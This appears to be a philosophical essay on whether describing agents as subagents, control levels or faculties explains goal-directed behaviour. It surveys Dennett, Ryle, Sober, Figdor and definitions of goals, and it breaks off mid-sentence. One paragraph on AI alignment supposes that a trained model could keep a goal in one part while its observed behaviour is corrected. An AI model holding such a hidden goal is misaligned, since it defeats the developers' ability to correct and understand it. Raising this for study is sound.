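# Do hierarchical and compositional accounts of agency explain goal-directed behaviour or only relocate it?

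## What does it mean to explain a goal, and what does it mean only to relocate it?

Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence often describe an agent as made of smaller agents, or as a stack of controllers in which each level sets goals for the one below. They have described people, animals and firms this way, and more recently AI systems. Critics answer that such descriptions only move the goal to a part of the agent and leave it as puzzling as before.

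A woman gets up from her desk to make coffee, finds a ladder blocking the kitchen door, and goes round through the hall instead. Saying that she took the long way because a coffee-seeking part of her took over adds nothing to the fact that she was seeking coffee, though it sounds like psychology. If she had made tea, we could have explained that in the same way, with a tea-seeking part.

A different sort of answer might be that some hours without caffeine leave her restless, and her memory links that restlessness to the kitchen. Her stored layout of the house yields several routes, the sight of the ladder rules out those through that door, and the shortest remaining route triggers walking. None of these steps includes a desire for coffee, but together they bring her to the kettle. The account also has implications that could turn out false, such as that a guest with the same craving but no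 knowledge of the house should stop at the ladder. The sketch is surely too crude as brain science, but it at least has the form of an explanation.

### The terms

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to bring about a particular outcome and adjusts when circumstances change so that it still does. Dennett (1971) illustrates this in *Intentional Systems*, arguing against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to find laws linking stimuli directly to bodily responses. In the example, someone trains a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food, then moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had learned only a string of movements, it would jab its nose into empty air, but everybody expects it to take a fifth step.

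An agent is a system that is usefully described as pursuing goals in the light of information about its surroundings. The definition mentions information because agents act on how things seem to them. Dennett's example is a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If he sees the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads distort the apparent length of lines, he will press the button under the line that looks longer. Likewise, the woman would have gone round by the hall if she had merely believed that the ladder was there.

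A decomposition describes a whole as parts plus a rule for how the parts together produce what the whole does. The rule is easy to forget. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, tells of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the University is. There is no further building to show him, because the University is just the way everything he has seen is organised. Somebody who searches the woman's head for the part that has her goal could be making the same mistake, since there may be no such part.

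A subagent is a part of an agent that is itself described as having goals, and an agent described as made of subagents is a composite agent. A homunculus, literally a little man, is a part credited with the very ability meant to be explained in the whole. An apparent explanation only relocates a goal if it assigns the goal to a part, a level or an observer and leaves it unexplained there, as with the coffee-seeking part. The classic example is the doctor in Molière who says that a sleeping powder works because it has the power to bring on sleep. On Dennett's reading, Skinner suspected that all talk of beliefs and desires was like this, too easy to fit to any data.

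An account that only relocates a goal can still be true and useful. For example, a firm may want to expand because one faction on its board does, and a rival who learned this would know whom to watch. But this knowledge would not help her if her question was what it is for a faction to want something.

### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. His example is a chess-playing computer as its opponent sees it.

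From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's reply by using its actual state and the laws of nature to trace energy through its circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. People mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when the machine does nothing because it is unplugged.

Someone who takes the design stance predicts a machine's move by ignoring what the machine is made of, assuming that every component does its job, and following the program. She can divide the machine into large components, such as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or into smaller ones, such as multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Her prediction will fail if the machine malfunctions.

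From the intentional stance she ignores the program as well. She credits the machine with goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), information about the board, and enough rationality to act on both, then works out its best move and predicts that it will make it. This prediction will fail if the design is flawed, even if nothing has broken. In 1971 Dennett thought this method was still a human player's best hope, because the strongest programs had grown too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

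So the same machine, making the same move, has a goal under one description and only voltages under another. Dennett (1981) concluded in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. He thought the stance works widely, even on clams and thermostats, and he described an electrician who got good results by supposing that lightning wants to find the best way to ground.

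This looks too generous, and Jonathan Bennett suggests a sensible restriction in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. It is not credible that physiology will reveal anything that all those episodes share and other behaviour lacks, but they are united by their goal. By that standard the woman qualifies easily, since on another day she might walk to a café or ask her son to put the kettle on. A thermostat looks doubtful, because the same switch closes in the same way every time and a description of the switch already covers all the cases.

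Even where the intentional stance predicts behaviour well, its success needs explaining. Dennett points out that if horoscopes did predict some people's lives, we would want to know why, and the astrologers might have no idea. To say that the woman went round by the hall because observers can predict her well by treating her as wanting coffee would relocate her goal to the observers. Dennett himself does not think that the pattern exists only in observers' minds. *The intentional stance* contrasts an Earthling, who predicts what people will do from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts only the physical paths. To anyone without the intentional strategy, the Earthling's success would look miraculous. A complete record of the woman's muscle contractions would likewise leave out the fact that she would have reached the kitchen by either door.

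The pattern is real, then, but citing it does not explain it. In the 1971 paper, Dennett says that a theorist who calls a brain event a signal or a command takes out a "loan of intelligence", because a signal is no use without something that can read it. Taking the loan is fine, and Dennett thinks research could hardly proceed otherwise. But to give an explanation, the theorist has to repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the reader's job without understanding anything. The coffee sketch contains such a loan, because something has to pick the shortest route, and "pick" is a word for what people do. A routine that adds up distances and returns the smallest total would repay this loan.

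In terms of the three stances, an explanation begins with an intentional description of the whole and ends with a design description whose parts need no intentional description. On Balderas Rosas's account of the design stance, in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (2014), the functions of the subsystems must be both simpler than the ability being explained and different in kind from it. A theorist who attributes psychological states to the subsystems and explains no further has only redescribed what needed explaining.

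### Three kinds of parts

Much of the disagreement about whether decomposition explains goals comes from running together three quite different things that go by the name.

One approach is to decompose an agent into subagents with goals of their own. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit gives the examples of corporations and their departments, and states and their citizens. He calls the larger agents superagents, and is interested in systems where the intentional stance is useful at two or more layers. A firm usually meets this condition, while a random crowd does not. The condition helps identify composite agents, but Kulveit admits that he cannot yet say satisfactorily what makes something one, and he would like a mathematical theory of this.

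Subagents can explain more than the example of the coffee-seeking part suggests, provided that their goals differ from the goal of the whole. Suppose a firm's head of sales wants market share, its head of finance wants lower costs and its chief lawyer wants no lawsuits. After they bargain, the firm adopts the goal of expanding slowly into one neighbouring country, which none of them had proposed. Their goals and the rules of the bargaining explain why the firm has this goal and no other. They do not explain how anything comes to have a goal at all, because the three executives already had goals before the bargaining began.

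A decomposition into levels of control instead has each level set a target for the one below, which acts to close the gap between that target and its current reading. A timer, for example, sets the temperature for a thermostat, which switches the boiler. In the woman's case, getting coffee sets the target of reaching the kitchen, which sets the target of crossing the hall, which sets the target for the next step. Each lower target is explained by the one above it, so the account can explain her stride without attributing to it the goal of getting coffee. But this pushes the question up to the topmost target, which is set by something outside the account.

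Finally, an account can decompose an agent into faculties such as memory, perception and planning, which have functions but no goals. A satellite navigator, for example, finds the shortest route to any address but does not want to go anywhere. Dennett's multipliers and dividers are similar. Accounts of this kind are the least likely to relocate the goal, though theorists sometimes slip into writing about what the planner wants. Their typical weakness is that the same list of abilities fits almost any goal. Memory, eyesight and skill at finding routes could take the woman to the garden shed as easily as to the kettle, so something else must determine where she goes.

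Real theories have long mixed these up. Keil (2010), in *Über den Homunkulus-Fehlschluss*, an essay in German on the homunculus fallacy, goes back to Plato's picture of the soul as a chariot. One horse is noble and obedient. The other is wild and hardly heeds the whip, so it is a clear example of a subagent. The charioteer steers them both, so there are also levels of control. When Plato drops the metaphor, he calls the parts the desiring, the spirited and the reasoning, and the last of these sounds like a faculty. Freud switched from one kind of theory to another in mid-career. He began with a hydraulic model, in which psychic energy flows through something like a system of pipes and builds up pressure. From 1923 he divided the mind into the ego, the id and the superego, which he compared to the parties in a civil war. This later model gave the parts goals of their own, which Freud then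 needed to explain.

### If an inner agent explains the outer one, what explains the inner one?

The standard objection to inner agents is that they lead to a regress, and Ryle gave this objection its best-known modern form. In *The Concept of Mind* he attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent only if an inner act of considering the right rule comes first and guides it. Suppose a man is about to dive in and save someone from drowning. According to the legend, he must first recall a moral maxim. To do that he has to select a relevant maxim rather than a recipe or a rule of logic, and people can make such selections well or badly. The legend therefore requires him to think first about how best to think about what to do, and before that about how best to think about that, and so on without end, so he could never dive in.

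Ryle applies the same argument to volitions, the acts of will that some philosophers thought made our movements voluntary. If a man's volition to pull the trigger was not voluntary, it is absurd to say that it made the pulling voluntary. If the volition was voluntary, an earlier volition must have made it so, and so on without end. Ryle concludes that what separates sensible from silly operations is "not their parentage but their procedure".

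In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny named the wider mistake the homunculus fallacy. His definition, which Keil quotes, is the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects". In its most naive form, Kenny said, the fallacy posits a little man inside the man.

If a theorist explains the woman's pursuit of coffee by a part of her that pursues coffee, that part's pursuit needs explaining as much as hers did. He can explain it by a further part inside the first, and so on without end, or he can stop somewhere and leave the last part's pursuit unexplained.

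Keil doubts that Freud could keep his assumptions small by giving a part of the psyche only a modest ability. Mental abilities tend to occur together, so a theorist who assumes one usually ends up assuming the rest. To fight with the other parts as Freud describes, a part needs interests or drives of its own, and it must be able to follow or resist instructions and make decisions. It is hard to see how anything could do all this without a psyche, and the workings of the psyche were what Freud had set out to explain.

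Kenny's definition is about the misuse of words, which can distract from the real problem. Balderas Rosas separates three complaints that share a name: that a predicate which fits only a whole animal has been applied to a part, that the resulting explanation is empty, and that an inner spectator brings back mind-body dualism. Only the second bears on goals. Saying that your brain decided to have coffee may be loose but harmless, and a theorist could invent flawless technical terms for the coffee-seeking part and still explain nothing.

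The regress doesn't rule out parts with goals. It is a problem only for accounts that give a part the same ability as the whole, and only if every instance of that ability depends on a further one. Dennett tries to avoid it by making the parts less intelligent at each step until a machine could do their work, which is promising but has its own problems. Excluding exact copies of the whole also isn't enough. To avoid circularity altogether, an account has to pass several tests, and the fullest list has five.

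The question matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because predicting or shaping what a system pursues requires knowing at which level its goals are found. Kulveit suggests thinking of a model in training as composed of smaller ones, with one part tracking helpfulness to the user, another tracking harmlessness, and the whole changing as they interact. If that is right, developers who inspect each part separately could approve all of them and still misjudge what the system will do. If the goal instead belongs to a single part, developers could correct the whole system's behaviour in every situation they try and still leave that part unchanged.

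## Can breaking a mind into simpler minds end the regress?

The regress starts because the little man has all the abilities of the person he is supposed to explain. The usual response is to replace him with a committee whose members can each do less than the whole person, then replace each member with a committee of still less capable members, and so on until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them. The philosopher William Lycan called this strategy homuncular functionalism. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of the job it does, whatever it is made of.

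The psychologist Fred Attneave defended an early version in *In Defense of Homunculi* (1961). *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017) quotes the key passages to attack them. Attneave thought that a regress follows only if the little man has to do everything. He allowed little men inside little men, provided that each had an outer layer of functions that the next one in lacked. This condition guarantees an end, because if a person has forty functions and each layer inward has at least one fewer, there can be at most forty layers.

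Attneave described the innermost layer in less detail. He suggested that for any behaviour, at least one neuron must "decide" whether to start it, which credits the neuron with something people do.

In 1968, Jerry Fodor defended the homunculus with the example of a little man in the head who ties our shoes by following a rulebook. In a passage that Pasanek (2011) reprints in an online collection of metaphors for the mind, Fodor says that the explanatory power of his theory lay in the instructions. An instruction to cross the left lace over the right is informative because it could be wrong about how people tie their shoes. The little man is a temporary stand-in for whatever faculties apply the instructions, and Fodor admitted that he knew of no correct theory of those faculties. On this view, a homunculus marks what a theory has yet to explain.

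The best-known version is in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978), and he quotes and then corrects it in *Competition in the brain* (2008). A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English starts with a chart of evaluators, rememberers, discriminators and overseers, which are undisguised homunculi. She then breaks each into smaller and, more importantly, less clever ones, until they only add and subtract, or pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them. Dennett also proposed a test, which Nizami quotes. If the program works, we can be certain that no homunculi remain in the theory, presumably because there is nobody inside the computer to help it.

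### Recognising a face, three levels down

Suppose a man at a railway station recognises his sister on the opposite platform, although she has cut her hair and the light is poor. Here is a deliberately crude way to divide what he does.

A system that recognises faces can be divided into three simpler parts. A finder marks the region of the scene that contains a face. A measurer turns that region into a short list of numbers, such as the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, corrected for how far away the face is. A matcher compares the list with lists stored earlier and returns the name attached to the closest one. None of these parts recognises anybody. The finder works the same way on strangers, the measurer works equally well on a portrait, and the matcher never processes light or images.

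The matcher can be divided further. A fetcher brings up the stored lists one at a time, a subtractor adds up the differences between each stored list and the new one, and a keeper holds the smallest total so far, with its name. If the new list is 62, 41, 30 and the sister's stored list is 61, 43, 30, the total difference is 3. A neighbour's list of 55, 48, 33 gives 17, so the keeper still holds the sister's name. None of these three parts does anything specific to faces, so they could also match fingerprints or wines.

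Three levels down, the keeper consists of a store, a comparator and a switch. When the new total is smaller than the stored one, the comparator sends a signal that makes the switch overwrite the store. The comparator works without any record of the search it belongs to. A balance scale could do its job if someone converted the totals into weights.

The man's brain surely doesn't do it this way. The example only shows how a division can make progress, with each level free of something the level above still had to do. It also shows how easily a theorist can fool herself, because only the matcher, the easy part, was broken down completely. The finder and the measurer are still little men, and most of the difficulty is in finding a face in a crowded scene and measuring it in bad light.

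Dennett recognises this trade-off in *Brainstorms*, where he says that a rawer representation needs a more sophisticated interpreter, and that later homunculi can be simpler because earlier ones have done some of the work. Nizami thinks this is backwards because it seems to put the clever homunculi near the eye and the stupid ones in the brain. But the early stages of a process needn't be near the eye, and the finder and the measurer could be in the brain too. The trade-off does mean that a theorist who presents a very simple part should also say what prepared its input.

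Dennett's test also has limits. A working program shows that faces can be recognised without little men, but the man might recognise them another way. The program also shows this only for the tasks it performs. If the man feels a rush of familiarity when he sees his sister, the three levels don't explain that feeling.

### Do the parts have to be simpler?

Philosophers came to assume that explaining a mind as a committee of smaller minds avoids a regress because the members are stupid. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, asked why they need to be, when explanations in other sciences have no similar requirement. The movement of the planets may depend on atoms whose components move in the same way. An animal may digest its food partly because a parasite in its gut digests it, and nobody worries that this explanation leads to a regress.

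He also denied that explanations using clever homunculi are empty in the way that Molière's explanation of sleeping powder is. If surgeons opened a man's head and found a panel of intelligent little people connected to his senses and limbs, they would explain very well how he avoids walking into walls. The theory is outrageously false, and an empty theory could not be false.

Sober answers that we may want to explain either what caused a particular event or what a kind of process is. A part with the same ability as the whole can explain a particular event. If a little man were looking at Sober's retinal images, that might explain why Sober now sees the page in front of him. It could not explain what seeing is, because the little man sees too, and his seeing would also need explaining. In the same way, the faction on the firm's board explains the firm's decision but not what wanting is.

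The parts have to be simpler than the mind they make up only if the aim is to explain how there can be goals at all, rather than to explain a particular agent's behaviour.

In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* (2018), Figdor goes further than Sober and denies that there is any fallacy to avoid. She argues that scientists routinely and harmlessly credit parts with the same abilities as the whole. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Psychologists do this too. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of learning in which a learner keeps adjusting its predictions, and they meant it to apply to groups of neurons as well as to dogs and people. Twenty years later Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate activity recorded from neurons.

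According to Figdor, rotation is unmysterious in both planets and atomic nuclei because we know it from spinning tops and have equations for determining when something is rotating. Psychology is now acquiring such equations. Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for choices between two options. Suppose an experimenter shows students blurry pictures and asks them to press one key for a house and another for a face. In the model, evidence for each answer accumulates, with some noise, until it reaches a threshold, and then the student responds. A higher threshold makes the answers slower and more accurate, as happens when experimenters ask for accuracy over speed. In 2014 other researchers applied the model to fruit flies to see whether a genetic flaw that also affects humans changes how the flies decide, though nobody could know in advance that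 the model would fit them.

If the same equations also fit a part of the brain, Figdor would accept that the part decides too. An explanation that included this claim would be incomplete until someone described how the part decides, but it wouldn't be circular. Ever-stupider homunculi would then be unnecessary, which is why she calls them idle posits.

Figdor is right that repeating an ability isn't circular in itself. But in the drift-diffusion model, one part adds up evidence and another checks whether the total has passed a threshold, much like the adders and number-pickers at the bottom of Dennett's chart. If the students actually decide this way, the model explains their choices by parts that do something simpler than choosing. If it merely summarises how their speed and accuracy vary, it may show that flies and students have something in common, but we still need a mechanism, as Figdor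 accepts. Her argument removes the requirement that every step down lead to something less clever, but someone must eventually explain how the ability works.

### Is the bottom level really mindless?

Nizami complains that Attneave and Dennett assumed what they had to show. Some of his case rests on defining a homunculus as an exact match for its host, so that a simpler one isn't a homunculus at all. The blog Conscious Entities (2013) makes a similar point, that Dennett's simplest homunculi should be called black boxes, but treats it as a quibble, which seems right. Nizami also objects that neurons do not sit inside other neurons, so homunculi made of neurons could not be nested. But an army has divisions, companies and platoons even though soldiers do not sit inside other soldiers. Nizami considers this comparison himself and rejects it, without much argument, as a way of organising homunculi.

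A better argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who criticised Dennett's *Brainstorms* in 1980. Margolis said that however numerous and simple we make the parts, each will still handle information or serve a purpose. Even a homunculus that only picks the larger of two numbers is still making a selection. On this view, Dennett gets only as far as parts that are very slightly mental, never to non-mental ones, before he claims that a machine could take over.

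One possible reply uses the example of the kitchen scales. Weight and leverage completely explain why they tip towards the heavier pan. We could say that the scales "pick" that pan, but someone with no concept of picking could predict the movement just as well, so we lose nothing by dropping the word. At the lowest level of a good decomposition, we should be able to drop every word like it. Margolis reasonably demanded that Dennett analyse a person's abilities into those of the homunculi "without remainder". No general argument could meet that demand. Someone has to take a particular ability, such as finding a face in a crowd, and show that the homunculi's abilities fully account for it.

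Nizami prefers to say that deciding, comparing and interpreting emerge from the activity of the brain's enormous number of neurons, and that no smaller part of the brain does any of them. That may be right, but he also suggests that true emergence might be incomprehensible rather than just not yet understood, in which case it could not explain anyone's goals.

John Searle's objection, which Nizami also reports, is about whether the machine at the bottom is really computing. Searle says theorists always treat the brain as if an agent inside it were using it to compute, and that without the agent there is only an electronic circuit. A circuit that passes on the higher of two voltages picks the larger number if higher voltages stand for larger numbers. If an engineer decides that higher voltages stand for smaller numbers, the same circuit picks the smaller one. The wiring doesn't determine which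 it does, so it seems that someone has to interpret the voltages, and that interpreter looks like the little man again.

However, the circuit has the same effects however we interpret it. In the face example, the comparator's signal throws a switch, the switch determines which name stays in the store, and the name affects whether the man waves. If we relabelled all the voltages, he would still wave at his sister. Searle's point counts against theorists who treat computation as a basic fact about the brain and expect the brain's goals to follow from it. Theorists who can say what each part causes don't need computation to be a basic fact.

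The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to the higher levels instead. In 2003 they argued that psychological words apply only to a whole human being or animal, so it makes no sense to say that part of a brain remembers or decides. They call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the logic of parts and wholes. Balderas Rosas uses their argument to pose a dilemma for Dennett. If Dennett describes parts of the brain in psychological words, he commits the fallacy. If he avoids those words, he cannot take the intentional stance towards the parts, so he cannot begin his decomposition.

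Bennett and Hacker allow that a word can have a derivative, extended or figurative sense, or a new sense altogether. Dennett took one of these options, saying that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of our abilities. Figdor thinks this is too convenient, because it lets Dennett dismiss any memory that scientists find in a part of the brain as not real memory. But whether the regress ends depends on whether the theorist can eventually do without the psychological words. In the face example, "fetcher" and "keeper" were figures of speech, and one level further down, a comparator, a switch and a store replaced the keeper.

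### Neurons with interests of their own

In 1978 Dennett expected the division to end at about the level of the neuron, which he took to be something like a simple switch. Thirty years later he decided he had stopped at least one step too early. He still thought the strategy was basically right, but he regretted some connotations of the words "committee" and "machine".

The word "committee" bothered Dennett because it suggested an orderly bureaucracy with clear lines of reporting. That description suits a computer, where every circuit gets all the power it needs and a scheduler gives each process its turn. Dennett now believed that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, as their single-celled ancestors did, and that the successful ones connect more effectively and have more influence on what the brain does. He thought they also compete for rewards such as dopamine and serotonin,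 which they use to gain still more influence. He compared most other cells in the body to sterile worker ants, which do their jobs without much competition.

He developed the idea in a 2013 talk. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the brain is "much more like anarchy with some elements of democracy" than a bureaucracy. Mind Hacks' *A brain of warring neurons* (2013) reprints a passage in which he describes neurons as having to be kept in line and properly rewarded, and as able to form coalitions and cabals.

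Dennett's evidence was how readily the brain reorganises itself. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, and the areas of its cortex that represented them separately soon shrank, which freed some of the cortex for other uses. When he removed the stitches, those areas returned to roughly their old size. Alvaro Pascual-Leone blindfolded people for eight weeks, and their visual cortex began to adapt to touch and reading Braille. Dennett asked why neurons should be so eager to take on new work. He suggested that an unemployed neuron stops receiving the chemicals it needs, then loses the receptors for them and dies.

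Dennett kept the rest of his account. In his 2013 talk *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, he still champions the view that the brain is a computer, though one quite unlike a laptop. He never claimed that neurons are conscious, and remarked that if they were, athlete's foot would be too. In the Big Think interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he calls the neuron a little agent but adds that it is ultimately a machine as well. By 2017, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he had moved the bottom level inside the cell, to motor proteins and microtubules, which he called "motiveless automata". The regress is therefore still finite, but it ends at a slightly lower level.

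It is less clear that the evidence requires neurons to have interests. One commenter in *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, an online discussion of the talk, suggests that the cortex may just be balancing its load. He compares it with a red-black tree, a way of storing data in branches that stay roughly equal in length. The tree seems to be trying to stay balanced, but the program only applies local rules that don't refer to length. Another commenter replies that bacteria choose among nutrients, eating the better ones first, and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria.

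Conscious Entities makes a different objection, to Dennett's suggestion that human neurons might have recovered some of the selfishness of their free-living ancestors, which he offered only as wild speculation. A neuron's life as a cell, in which it feeds and grows, is distinct from its job of passing on signals. If neurons went wild, it is their growth that would get out of control, and the result would be cancer, as Dennett recognised. The distinction also affects the more modest claim, because a neuron's need for food doesn't yet show that its signals are a way of getting it.

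By Jonathan Bennett's standard, saying that idle neurons seek the chemicals they need is informative only if no single chemical process covers all the ways they find work.

### Two hierarchies that may not meet

Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, argue that the revision creates a bigger problem for Dennett than he seems to recognise. They agree with him that neurons are not simple switches. Some signals pass between neurons through direct structural links rather than synapses. A neuron can also influence a whole circuit by releasing chemicals into the surrounding space, and it may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. They also accept that we may need the intentional stance to make sense of such complicated behaviour.

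But Dennett originally meant the intentional stance to fade out at lower levels. If neurons have goals, the language of goals returns at the level where it was supposed to have disappeared. An intentional description of a neuron should mention only what matters to the neuron, so the neuron's goals would not be reduced versions of the person's.

Gessell and De Brigard imagine a network of neurons that predicts whether some property P is present and then checks. A theorist who starts from neurons would describe this network, and then perhaps a larger network that contains it, in terms of what each one predicts. A theorist who starts from the person would divide that person's memory into parts that encode and parts that retrieve. P need not appear in the second theorist's account, so the two theorists may identify different parts.

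This would be awkward for neuroscientists, who often design experiments to find the parts of the brain that encode or retrieve memories. Gessell and De Brigard ask whether a region that becomes active during such an experiment is doing a job in the person's memory or a job that matters only to the network. They even wonder whether cognitive neuroscience is possible if there is no clean way to match the two kinds of job.

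They show only that the two hierarchies might fail to meet, not that they do. The clerks in an insurance office want their wages and hope to be home by six. A chart of how the office settles claims can be accurate without mentioning being home by six. An arrangement such as a bonus for each claim settled connects the clerks' wishes to the work on the chart, so that people who want one thing end up doing another. Dennett needs an arrangement like this for neurons. In the 2008 essay he says that a chemical economy harnesses their competitive talents, and he names some of the currencies, but he doesn't say how neurons that compete for dopamine would come to recognise somebody's sister. Conscious Entities raises a similar worry about his theory of consciousness, that it is unclear how competition between rival drafts produces well-formed sentences.

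The regress still ends if each step down leaves less to explain, since there is only so much to explain at the start. But a chart of smaller and smaller boxes doesn't show that each step does leave less. In 1980 the AI researcher Allen Newell complained that many models in psychology still contained a little man called "the executive". Twenty years later Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver were breaking the executive into subfunctions, and they wrote that it remained to be seen whether they would dissolve the homunculus or merely divide it. Suppose someone splits the executive into a planner, a monitor and a goal-setter, then splits the goal-setter into several parts that propose goals and one that chooses among them. The chart now has two more levels, but the part that chooses has the job the executive had at the start.

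## What must an account of goals say to avoid circularity?

A component labelled "goal-setter" explains a goal only if we can describe how it works without using "goal" or a synonym such as "aim" or "purpose". The main attempts to do this define goals in terms of feedback, evolutionary history, self-maintenance, prediction, or what a system would do if its actions had different effects.

We can test these definitions on a thermostat and an animal looking for food. Most people would say the animal has a goal, but they disagree about the thermostat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite some authors who count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents and others, including the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, who do not. We should be able to apply a definition to the thermostat without first deciding what the thermostat wants, even if the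 result doesn't match anyone's intuitions.

### Steering by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to bring the discredited concept of purpose back into science. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, because it runs without heading for any final condition.

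Rosenblueth and colleagues were most interested in purposeful behaviour that works by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They also used feedback to explain failures. A machine that corrects itself too strongly overshoots its target, then overshoots further in the other direction, and so on until it misses altogether. They saw the same widening swings in patients with cerebellar disease who tried to lift a glass of water to their mouths.

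A thermostat fits this definition easily. An animal seeking food mostly fits it too, though a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight.

The definition of purposeful behaviour in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "goal", and the paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague. It also refers to "signals from the goal", which makes sense for a torpedo chasing a ship but not for a thermostat, since no signals come from 20 degrees. We can repair this by saying that a system steers by error if it has a stored value, registers a current one, and acts in a way that shrinks the difference. An engineer could check whether a device does that without knowing what it is for.

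The repaired version must still specify which outcome is the goal. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people often pursue things that aren't there. Suppose the woman's son finished the coffee last night. She still goes round through the hall, although no signal can reach her from coffee that isn't there. A stored value helps because she can remember coffee that no longer exists.

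Israel Scheffler discussed this difficulty in 1959 along with another, that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also keeps its metal strip at a certain curve and stops the olive oil in the kitchen from going cloudy. Whenever the house cools, the boiler restores all three. The stored value doesn't help much with this second difficulty, because in an old thermostat it is only the position of a screw, which corresponds equally well to the temperature and to the curve of the strip.

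### The effects that explain a trait

The philosophers Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan both defined purpose without using the word "goal". In the 1970s Wright proposed that an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if doing it tends to bring about that outcome and the animal does it because of that tendency. Millikan gave a stricter, evolutionary version, in which a trait's purpose is the effect that helped the trait's ancestors to survive and reproduce.

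On this view, a mouse turns towards the smell of food in order to eat, because mice that turned that way in the past ate and left more offspring. The mouse still has this goal in an empty maze, because the searching it inherited used to help mice eat and reproduce. Appealing to history also rules out many of a behaviour's effects as goals. For example, mice scatter crumbs when they eat, but this is not a goal of eating because it never helped them to have young.

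However, a system's history doesn't always single out one goal, or the goal we need to predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Judged by its history, the mouse's goal is cheese, because it would have lost the habit if the yellow things it found had never been food. But if somebody put a yellow sponge in the maze, the mouse would presumably run to it. To predict the mouse's next move, we should say that its goal is to find yellow things.

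A thermostat is on the wall because it keeps the house warm, but this explanation depends on an engineer and a householder having wanted a warm house. The thermostat's goal therefore derives from theirs. This account isn't circular if evolution can explain their goals without appealing to another designer, but it leaves the thermostat with no goal of its own.

The best-known objection concerns systems that have only just formed. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of him. Suppose lightning had made such a copy of the woman this morning. The copy would get up for coffee, find the ladder and go round through the hall, but it would have no ancestors and no past. Millikan accepts that it would have no purposes.

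This is consistent but awkward for anyone who wants to explain behaviour, because the copy's brain would move its legs exactly as the woman's brain moves hers. Evolution explains why creatures with brains that can find coffee exist. An account of how those brains find it must also apply to the copy.

### Staying alive

Other theorists start from the fact that living things have to maintain themselves. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde gave an influential definition of agency on this basis in 2009. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, divide it into four conditions. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms that regulate its interactions with the world, and adapts its actions in light of those goals or norms.

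Put like that, the definition is circular, since "goals" is one of the conditions. Barandiaran and his colleagues avoid this by deriving the norms from what the organism needs to survive. A bacterium has to take in sugar to rebuild the membrane and enzymes it uses to take in sugar. If it fails, it falls apart, so some conditions are better for it than others, whether or not anyone observes it. Di Paolo had already argued in 2005 that the organism must also register when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them. A candle flame doesn't meet this requirement, because although it keeps itself going by melting wax, it does nothing to find more when the wax runs low.

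A hungry animal passes. The thermostat fails, because it would last about as long in a freezing house as in a warm one.

"Norm" here means the conditions in which an organism goes on existing, which biologists can discover, so it isn't just another word for "goal". But this gives us only one goal, staying alive, and we have to derive the rest from it. That is hard to do for salmon, which swim upriver to spawn and then die there, for the woman, who could live perfectly well without coffee, or for a hunger striker, who refuses food on purpose. We might extend the idea to habits, which also keep themselves going because each repetition makes the next more likely, but it is less obvious what goes wrong for anyone when a habit lapses.

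### Putting a number on a mouse's goal

Dennett thought that a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it has one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. We want to know how much it helps to assume that the mouse is trying to get the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues express that assumption as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.

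The assumption doesn't yet predict anything definite, since an expert cheese-seeker and a clumsy one behave differently. So the authors construct a family of imaginary cheese-seekers, one for each possible level of success. Each is as random as it can be at its level, so that the predictions depend only on the goal and on how good the seeker is at reaching it. They then pick the imaginary seeker that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its predictions with guessing at random:

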